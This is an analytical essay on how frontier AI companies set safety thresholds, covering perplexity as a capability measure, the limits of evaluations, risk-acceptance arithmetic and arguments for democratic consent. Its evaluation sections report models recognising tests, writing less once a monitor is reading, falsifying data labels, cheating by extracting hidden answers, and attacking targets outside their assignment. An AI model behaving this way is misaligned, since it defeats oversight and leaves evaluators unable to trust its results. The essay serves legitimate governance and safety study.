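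OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it would struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability. Engineers can calculate the load on a wing from well-understood physics, but nobody has an equivalent theory for predicting what a larger model will do. The proposed practices covered only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models within the company or by customers.

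OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had gone further, introducing safety cases and requiring a model to pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before release to customers. During training, OpenAI is less sure how a model will behave, so it relies more on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, the case for its safety has to rely more on its good behaviour.

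An internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. No outside body has to accept the argument before training continues. thezvi doubted that the September practices would be enough, but thought that full adoption would put companies far ahead of where they were.

### OpenAI's November proposals

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles for standards that all frontier companies would share. They wanted evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI may become, and they wanted companies to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

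The limit on how far AI may surpass people would apply even to a perfectly aligned system (one that does what people intend), because OpenAI reasoned that people may be unable to control something vastly beyond their understanding. Developers could raise the limit as people gain confidence in safety techniques and as human capabilities grow. Under the other principle, a company would need adequate protections for a particular step, much as it does under its own framework, but its competitors would have to meet the same standard, so it would not fall behind for being cautious.

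For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the criteria to focus on monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI reports that its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable.

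### Perplexity as a yardstick

To say when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI proposes perplexity alongside other evaluations. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Perplexity summarises how much probability it gave to the tokens that actually came next. If those probabilities are *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ for a text of *n* tokens, then:

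log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens in a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. Their product is 0.04, whose natural logarithm is about −3.22. Dividing by four and reversing the sign gives a log-perplexity of about 0.80. The perplexity is about 2.24, so on average the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between slightly more than two equally likely tokens. If a better model gave the first token a probability of 0.6 and the others the same probabilities, the log-perplexity would fall to about 0.76.

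A fall of that size can accompany a large change in ability. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. In the paper, Pachocki says he expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probabilities its models gave to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the mathematics model, and would reach about 50% at 0.68 to 0.70.

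Pachocki argues for the measure because of that ignorance. A threshold for hacking works only if someone has thought of hacking and built a test for it. A ceiling on general predictive skill could stop developers before they reach abilities that nobody has thought to test for. He also fears that, as soon as 2027, AI could produce improvements in pretraining faster than safety researchers could respond to them.

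Pachocki named two more problems with perplexity, besides the difficulty of comparing companies' scores and the fact that it misses progress outside pretraining. It does not correspond to any task that people care about. A model's score also has a minimum, because no text is perfectly predictable, but nobody knows what that minimum is. Near it, smaller improvements in the score would bring larger jumps in intelligence.

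Written reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI's scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Perplexity also has a floor, so a regulator that allowed equal steps in perplexity would be allowing larger and larger steps in ability.

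Scores from different companies are difficult but possible to compare. OpenAI measured its scores on its own internal code, which outsiders normally cannot obtain. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested one of its own models on the same data and reported 0.819. The result was directly comparable because both companies divide text into tokens in the same way. A model that uses longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so its average score differs for the same text. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested removing that difference by measuring the score per byte of text instead of per token. Companies would still need a common test set that none of them had trained on.

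Researchers outside OpenAI disagreed about the value of perplexity as a measure. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric for setting limits. Google DeepMind researchers cautioned that a low score does not prove that a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The score compares models only with one another, so it cannot by itself show how far a model exceeds human intelligence.

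The proposal is still far from a working rule. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot (NDTV Profit, 2026).

### Companies can rewrite their own rules

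A company's safety thresholds bind it only as long as it chooses to keep them. In *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (April 2026), Hashim objected that the public was relying on a private company "grading its own homework". He wrote that GPT-5.5 might be perfectly safe, but that no frontier developer should be the one to decide.

Critics' clearest example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the 2023 promise to pause when safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, which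 could leave the world less safe.

Anthropic's delay in November shows that it can still slow down without that promise. But thezvi had judged in September that the company had a clear edge among the most capable models, so the delay does not show what Anthropic would do if it were behind. OpenAI has a clause that lets it adjust its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

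Some revisions make the rules stricter. OpenAI wrote its first framework in 2023, well before any model came near the Critical level. By August 2026 it was rewriting the document to strengthen monitoring and add safeguards earlier in development, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. If the company had been unable to change its original rules, it would have kept the gaps that the July attack exposed. But the same managers can also loosen the rules, and a company is most tempted to loosen a threshold when one of its models is about to cross it.

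Amodei wants legislation that blocks companies from training or deploying models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match, WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported. He considers voluntary measures insufficient, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). He would also keep companies liable for damage caused by their carelessness even if they had followed the rules, Mynavi News reported, so passing a test would not excuse them from other precautions.

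California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, but lets each company choose its own thresholds. OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework in May to explain how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body for early 2027. A shared standard would make it harder for any one company to weaken a threshold, but the companies could still agree to weaken it together.

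Fixed legal thresholds become obsolete as tests go out of date. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. A legislature that wrote a particular score into law would soon have to amend that law. It could instead define the danger in general terms and let a public authority update the tests. A company that wanted a looser threshold would then have to persuade someone outside its management.

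## What safety tests can measure, and who chooses the acceptable risk

A public authority that took over setting safety thresholds from AI companies would still rely on much the same tests. In 2026 models often detected that they were being tested, and scores could change greatly depending on how evaluators ran the tests. Even a perfect test would only estimate how dangerous a model is, so someone would still have to decide how much danger to accept.

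### Models that recognise tests

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra for three days before its release, using six simulated settings where the model could deceive people or sabotage its work. Researchers could read the model's written reasoning for two of those days. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at its highest setting. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

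Astra seldom misbehaved in Apollo's tests. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified none in another 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm that false data would cause. If those runs were independent, they support 95% confidence that the true rate was below about 0.015%, but only in situations like the test. Apollo judged that, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and the testing time was so short, the low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. Apollo was commenting only on its own results, so the podcast host Rodriguez goes further than Apollo did in saying that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe.

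A model can also recognise a test without writing that down, so Apollo's percentages may be too low. OpenAI found that Astra had unusual control over its written reasoning. When told to write its reasoning in a particular way, it did so in 60.9% of medium-length samples, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one evaluation, Astra sometimes wrote much less once it knew that a monitor was reading.

Telling a model that it is being tested can show whether recognising a test changes its behaviour. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task measured agents' behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The comparison covers only one task, and peralice, who spent a couple of days on the work, called it very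 tentative.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of whether six models respect warnings they meet while working. The researchers compared a safety test with similar cases in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. When models correctly guessed what the test measured, they respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts. When they thought it measured resistance to planted malicious instructions, they did so in only 22.8%, perhaps because they took the warning itself for a planted instruction. The real cases matched the test only approximately, and six models is a small sample.

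The UK's AI Security Institute ran into a similar problem when it gave Astra simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated. If it attacked only targets it correctly believed were fake, the result would be much weaker evidence of what it would do to real targets.

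Because the error can run either way, a regulator cannot correct a model's score by subtracting a fixed amount. OpenAI suggests treating results from a test the model recognised much like results from a test whose questions it saw during training. OpenAI also tries to make tests resemble ordinary work. Before releasing Astra, it took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past use of Codex and had Astra produce the next step in each. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, much less often than in Apollo's tests but more often than the 0.76% in the original records. This method is good at finding common faults but less suited to finding rare catastrophic ones, because everyday programming may never give a model the opportunity to commit them.

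OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors, giving them large amounts of compute to search for failures. According to Infobae, the agents found models that used other people's credentials and models that fabricated records. But their findings depend on their access and resources, and don't show how often a fault occurs in real use, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*. An audit can give a regulator a reason to stop a model, but a clean audit doesn't tell the regulator how likely the model is to fail.

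### When a test runs out of hard tasks

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model's predicted chance of success is 50%.

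In May 2026 METR added a warning to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks were that long, as The Decoder pointed out. The next month METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating:

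- Counting it as failure gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours.

METR considered none of these figures robust. If a law required extra safeguards at 50 hours, whether they applied to GPT-5.6 Sol would depend on the scoring method. Either method is defensible, because a model that steals the answer has not shown the skill being tested but has shown another skill that may be dangerous. METR used other benchmarks and the general trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research.

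Shorter horizons are uncertain too. In March, METR (2026) estimated that its choice of tasks often created uncertainty of a factor of two in each direction, and found that reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models and found that tasks taking people anywhere from two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase in a model's horizon therefore represents much less progress from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours.

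The measure may also exaggerate what models can do outside the test. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that models complete much shorter tasks in real research than the forecasts suggest. He had little or no comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. If he is right, a threshold based on benchmark horizons could stop a company too early.

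METR responded by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Tasks like this test judgement better than programming puzzles do, but they take up experts' time and are harder to score consistently. A pacing rule also has to specify what happens when a model exceeds a test's range, because if the company may carry on until a harder test exists, the most capable models will face the weakest checks.

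### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules a player has to work out. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, tested Astra with two harnesses (the software that connects a model to a task). The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

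| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are its best results on two different harnesses, and they come from different effort settings. Many reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains in correcting its own coverage. On that harness, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much the set-up mattered for GPT-5.6 Sol.

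ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they serve different purposes. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models. A safety test needs the strongest set-up that evaluators can build, since attackers will look for one too. Even then, a model that was below a threshold in March could cross it in June because someone had written better software around it, so a regulator would have to retest models even if the models themselves had not changed.

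The format of a safety test can be similarly misleading. In November, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests can miss harm that emerges over a conversation, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. For example, a model might refuse a dangerous request at first but agree after the user rephrases it several times.

### A trial with people

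Whether AI helps beginners do dangerous biology depends on the beginners as well as the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet. They attempted laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from genetic material.

The main outcome was completing the core sequence of tasks. In the AI group 5.2% (about four people) completed it, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the internet group. The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but none of those differences was significant either. When the researchers pooled the tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible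 range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but weak evidence that they gave no dangerous help. So few people finished that, on a standard calculation, the trial had at best about a one in four chance of detecting a true doubling of the completion rate. The models were also out of date by the time the results appeared. Requiring a new trial before every release would add months of delay, but relying on the last trial would mean judging new models by how older ones performed.

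Anthropic and OpenAI have sometimes added safeguards because inconclusive evidence left them unable to rule out danger. That policy accepts some unnecessary delay to avoid a worse mistake, so it already includes a judgement about how bad each mistake would be.

### From a probability to a decision

Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous. Proceeding with a dangerous model costs *H*, stopping a safe one costs *D*, and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of proceeding is then *pH*, and the expected cost of stopping is (1 − *p*)*D*. Proceeding is better when:

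*pH* < (1 − *p*)*D*

which is the same as:

*p* < *D* / (*D* + *H*)

If wrongly proceeding and wrongly stopping are equally bad, the limit is a 50% chance that the model is dangerous. If wrongly proceeding is 20 times as bad, the limit is 1/21, or about 4.8%. At 1,000 times, it is about 0.1%. Two experts could therefore read the same test results, agree that a model has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and still disagree about whether to proceed. The one who thinks catastrophe is 20 times as bad as delay would proceed, while the one who thinks it is 1,000 times as bad would stop. Further testing of the model would not settle their disagreement about how much worse catastrophe is than delay.

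The quality of the test matters more when the estimate is close to the limit. Suppose experts think a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and they have a test that every safe model passes and 90% of dangerous models fail. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 1.1%. Now suppose that a dangerous model detects the test half the time and passes whenever it does. The test then catches only 45% of dangerous models, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 5.8%. With the limit at 4.8%, the company could proceed after the first pass but not after the second.

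A company may also weigh the harm differently from the public. Suppose the harm to everyone is 1,000 times the loss from delay, but the company expects to bear only a fiftieth of that harm. For the company, the harm is then only 20 times the loss from delay, so the highest risk it would accept rises from 0.1% to 4.8%. Its managers could be honest and careful and still accept almost 50 times as much risk as the public should.

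The formula covers a single decision. If companies released ten models, each with an independent 4.8% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be about 39%. The formula also leaves out the option of running more tests and assumes that people can compare the two losses. Many would refuse to assign a value to human extinction, or would want the acceptable risk set lower because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards.

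### Inductive risk

Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. The worse a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence needs to be. For example, the claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison needs more evidence than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

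Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave decisions to others, who may use the same finding for purposes with different stakes. On this view, evaluators would publish the probability that a model is dangerous, and a public body would choose the acceptable limit. Isaac Levi objected in 1960 that believing a hypothesis differs from acting on it, and that science has its own standards of evidence for belief. Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted that it is correct.

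Heather Douglas extended the argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), which showed that judgements about the consequences of error enter long before the final decision. Her examples included studies of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer. Different pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who worries more about missing a cancer risk than about needless regulation has a reason to count borderline cases as tumours.

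AI evaluators face similar borderline cases. The second-highest severity level in OpenAI's monitor is for misbehaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The monitor flagged Astra at that level or above in 0.063% of the simulated Codex tasks, and at the two levels below in 13.62%. Somebody had to decide how serious behaviour must be to count, and that decision changes the result far more than sampling error does.

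Gregor Betz defended value-free science in 2013 by arguing that scientists can avoid these choices if they state their uncertainty openly enough. METR did roughly this when it published all three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. This openness is worth requiring because it lets readers see how a disputed choice affects the result. It cannot remove every such choice, because an evaluator makes hundreds and can report only some. Whoever reads the report must still decide whether training continues.

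### Nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put numbers on acceptable risk in 1986, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its policy statement began with a goal in words: nuclear plants should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health. The NRC then made "significant" measurable:

- For an average person living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
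- For people in the surrounding area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

The first goal equals about five deaths per ten million people a year. Engineers cannot observe a risk that small directly, so the NRC's staff also use a more practical benchmark of one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. They estimate how often such damage would occur by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves, power supplies and operators. Worldwide, five reactors at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted down in about 20,000 reactor-years of commercial operation, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. That record is only a rough check on the calculations and includes older and foreign designs, but it suggests that calculated risks can be too low.

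The NRC's commissioners chose 0.1% rather than 1% or 0.01%, a choice that engineering could not settle. They first published a draft for comment and tried it out for two years. They also kept the goals separate from licensing rules, so a plant's operator could not use a low calculated risk to excuse a broken safety system.

### Numerical limits for AI

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) considered similar numbers for AI. A risk threshold might prohibit a model from raising the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider this more principled than a capability threshold because it limits the risk of harm directly. It is also harder to apply, because AI has no failure records comparable to those for pumps and valves. They therefore recommend that companies choose acceptable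 risks, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base most day-to-day decisions on those capability thresholds. They think regulators should ultimately define the acceptable risk.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar procedure. A company first states how much risk it will tolerate. It then works out which test results would indicate a given level of danger, and how strong its safeguards must then be to keep the remaining risk within that limit. For Astra, this would have supplied the missing minimum refusal rate. The procedure still depends on experts' estimates of how a test score translates into real harm, which could be wrong by a large factor.

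The AI Futures Project's suggested limit on existential risk, about 11% a year, is more than 200,000 times the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's limit for prompt deaths near a reactor. The two figures measure different things, because existential risk includes disasters that people would survive. The AI Futures Project also offered its number only as an example for an industry whose present risk it considers high. Even so, technical differences alone cannot explain a gap that large, which also reflects different views about how much danger people should tolerate in return for continued development.

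### Experts with a public mandate

One reply is that experts can legitimately choose the acceptable risk if the public has authorised them to. For example, Congress created the NRC, the president nominates its commissioners, and the Senate confirms them. Few voters could say what frequency of reactor core meltdowns is acceptable, and a legislature that voted on every technical limit would be slow and often mistaken. Experts are also better placed to notice when a proposed limit is too low for any test to verify.

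The reply succeeds only if the mandate includes some guidance on how to weigh a catastrophe against delay. A law that told a regulator to keep AI "acceptably safe" would leave the whole choice between 4.8% and 0.1% to the regulator's staff. A more useful law could name an existing risk for comparison, as the NRC did, or state roughly how much worse a catastrophe is than a year's delay. Experts could then turn that instruction into tests and limits. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes an as yet untested framework with a similar division of work for governments' own use of AI. Senior officials would decide how much risk to accept and approve the thresholds at which controls tighten. Institutions would also review their controls on a fixed cycle, because waiting for complete evidence leaves people exposed, while acting too early can entrench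 bad rules.

Douglas's argument implies that a law cannot completely divide the work between legislators and evaluators, because legislators cannot foresee every borderline case. A regulator can reduce the problem by publishing its scoring rules before a test and letting outsiders challenge them. It would also need evaluators whom the tested company cannot silence. METR could publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol only after OpenAI had reviewed and approved it. METR did not change its conclusions as a result of the review, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

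Experts at AI companies have no public mandate comparable to the NRC's. The European Union's code of practice, like California's law, lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable, though it asks them to justify their criteria. Most people exposed to that risk have no say in who writes the criteria.

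## The argument that the pace needs democratic consent

On CBS's *60 Minutes*, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman. "No one," Amodei answered. He said he was deeply uncomfortable that a few companies and a few people were making the decisions about AI. Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026), a column that quotes the exchange, argues that voters should not make those decisions, because a fearful society that voted on every advance would probably stop advancing.

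There are four main arguments for requiring democratic consent, based on imposed risk, affected interests, private power and irreversibility. A person can reject any one of them and still accept the others. Who has to consent depends on which argument is used.

### Imposed risk

1. People have a right that others not expose them to serious risks without adequate justification.
2. Companies that develop frontier models expose everyone to a serious risk.
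3. The benefits of AI do not justify that risk unless the people who face it have had a say.
4. Therefore, the companies may not continue without giving those people a say.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson defended a version of the first premise in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He thought other considerations could outweigh the right not to be put at risk, since otherwise nobody would be allowed to drive past a pedestrian. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who had examined the problem in *Imposing Risks* (1985), was more sceptical. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990) she doubted that people have a general claim against being put at risk, as distinct from a claim against being harmed. If she is right, a company that risked people's lives but happened to harm no one might have acted badly without violating anyone's rights, and it is harder to show that it needed their permission.

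People disagree about how large the risk is. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. The Blaze's opinion column *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) points out that such warnings have been wrong before. In 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that now looks primitive. That is a reason to distrust high estimates, but the argument for democratic consent does not depend on them, because even a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone would mean about eight million expected deaths.

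The weakest premise is the third. Hansson's own test for an acceptable risk requires the exposure to be part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage, but it does not mention consent. Road traffic roughly passes, because most people in danger from cars also benefit from them. Frontier AI might fail, because a farmer who never uses it would die in the same catastrophe as the companies' shareholders. But a government could try to make the system fair by sharing the gains, without asking anyone to vote. The argument for consent therefore also needs the premise that people cannot safely let others judge whether a system is fair to them.

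Hansson also warned, in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006), against applying the rules of medical consent to whole populations. A patient can veto her own operation, but a large project could never go ahead if every affected person had a veto. Asking people to accept or reject a finished plan also gives them no part in shaping it. The argument from imposed risk therefore supports giving people a share in writing the rules more than a single vote on whether to continue.

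### Affected interests

1. Everyone whose interests a decision affects should share in making it.
2. The pace of AI development affects nearly everyone's interests.
3. Therefore, nearly everyone should share in deciding the pace.

Robert Goodin examined the first premise in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). He began with the problem that a group cannot vote on who belongs to it, because someone must already have decided who may take part in that vote. Including everyone affected would solve this, but who is affected depends on what the group decides. If voters stop a training run, for example, nobody will lose a job to the model it would have produced. Goodin concluded that the principle has to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give almost everybody in the world a vote on almost everything. Giving everybody a vote seems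 absurd for a town's parking rules, but much less absurd for a technology that might kill people in every country.

Robert Nozick had already attacked the general idea that people should have a say in decisions that greatly affect them in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, four men propose to a woman, and her answer greatly affects all of them, but none of them should get a vote on it. One reply is that the men have no right to marry her, whereas people do have a right not to be killed. That reply limits the first premise to decisions that threaten people's rights, so the argument adds little to the argument from imposed risk.

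The argument from democratic consent adds something only if people also have a claim to help decide large social changes that violate nobody's rights. A translator who loses her customers to a cheaper AI system has suffered a loss, but under most legal systems nobody would have wronged her. Cooper complained to Amodei that nobody had voted for a "massive societal change". Of the four arguments, only the one from consent covers such a change even if AI is perfectly safe and no company has unusual power.

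### Private power

1. Anyone with great power over many people's lives needs authorisation from those people, even if they use it well.
2. The heads of a few AI companies have such power because they set the pace of frontier development.
3. Customers and company boards cannot authorise it on the public's behalf.
4. Therefore, the companies need authorisation from the public.

In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) defines power over people as the ability to change their prospects, their options, or their beliefs and desires. He measures it by how strongly it affects each person, how much of that person's life it covers, and how many people are subject to it. Exposing people to risk counts towards the strength of the effect. On his account, setting the pace of AI therefore involves a great deal of power, even though a company gives nobody orders by choosing when to start a training run.

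People who make such decisions are also easy to identify. In *Lecture I* (2024), Lazar contrasts them with the many people who shape slow, shared structures such as language, which no one person controls. The head of a technology company can change a system that billions of people use, as Mark Zuckerberg did when he altered Facebook's News Feed to reduce the spread of polarising posts. Although nobody could have authorised the English language, it makes sense to ask who authorised Zuckerberg to make that change.

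But private companies make decisions with serious consequences all the time. A manufacturer can ruin a town by closing its only factory, and no vote is required. Lazar's three measures can show that one company has more power than another, but not how much power is too much. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, a critic's post on Obsolete, compares Amodei to an entrepreneur who builds the first nuclear weapon and is merely open to governments having a say in its use. The comparison is persuasive only to someone who already thinks frontier AI is about as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

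Supporters of the companies suggest several sources of authorisation. The Townhall column claims that the market is a form of democracy, since companies learn from their customers what people want. But customers have influence in proportion to what they spend, and people who buy nothing have none, though they face the same danger. Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) considers users' agreement to terms and conditions and allows that consent has some role. But a user who agrees to the terms cannot consent to a risk on other people's behalf.

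*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that companies whose internal rules imitate courts and constitutions can make their decisions fairer without showing why they should have the power to decide. In *AGI and Democracy* (2024), Lazar and Pascal make a similar point about public consultations, in which the company still chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. They want democracies to decide first whether to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds the median human at every cognitive task. They argue that any development after that would need close democratic oversight and a well-funded public alternative to the private companies.

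### Irreversibility

1. A bare majority may decide for everyone partly because a later majority can reverse its decision.
2. Some steps in AI development are irreversible.
3. Therefore, those steps need approval from more than a bare majority.

The German sociologist Claus Offe developed the first premise in *Political Legitimation through Majority Rule?* (1983). People who lose a vote on taxes can campaign to change the rate, but no later vote can undo a permanent loss. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock had proposed that a group choose the size of the majority it requires by weighing the harm its decisions may do to outvoted members against the time and effort of reaching wider agreement. The greater the possible harm, the larger the majority should be.

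Few steps in AI development are clearly irreversible. A company can stop a training run or delete a finished model, but it cannot recall weights that it has published or that a thief has copied. Full recursive self-improvement might also be impossible to undo if the resulting systems resisted control. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that people have meaningful control over such steps only if they can intervene beforehand.

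Requiring a larger majority also favours whatever happens when the vote fails. If a step needs two-thirds approval, a 40% minority can block it, and the deaths of patients during the delay are irreversible too. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that waiting has extra value when a choice is permanent and better information is on the way. That favours delay only while researchers are learning something useful. The case for a larger majority is therefore strongest when a step is permanent, waiting does comparatively little lasting harm, and people would probably learn something useful by waiting.

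### What the public would approve, and by what majority

The narrowest option is to seek consent for each model. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and her colleagues point out that much of the risk could come from a few decisions, such as whether to begin a large training run or deploy a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggested that regulators might eventually approve individual runs, as they do rocket launches. He expected only a few companies to carry out such runs, once or twice a year. But Anthropic alone finished three new models between July and October 2026. Voters or legislators who had to approve every model would soon approve most of them without much thought.

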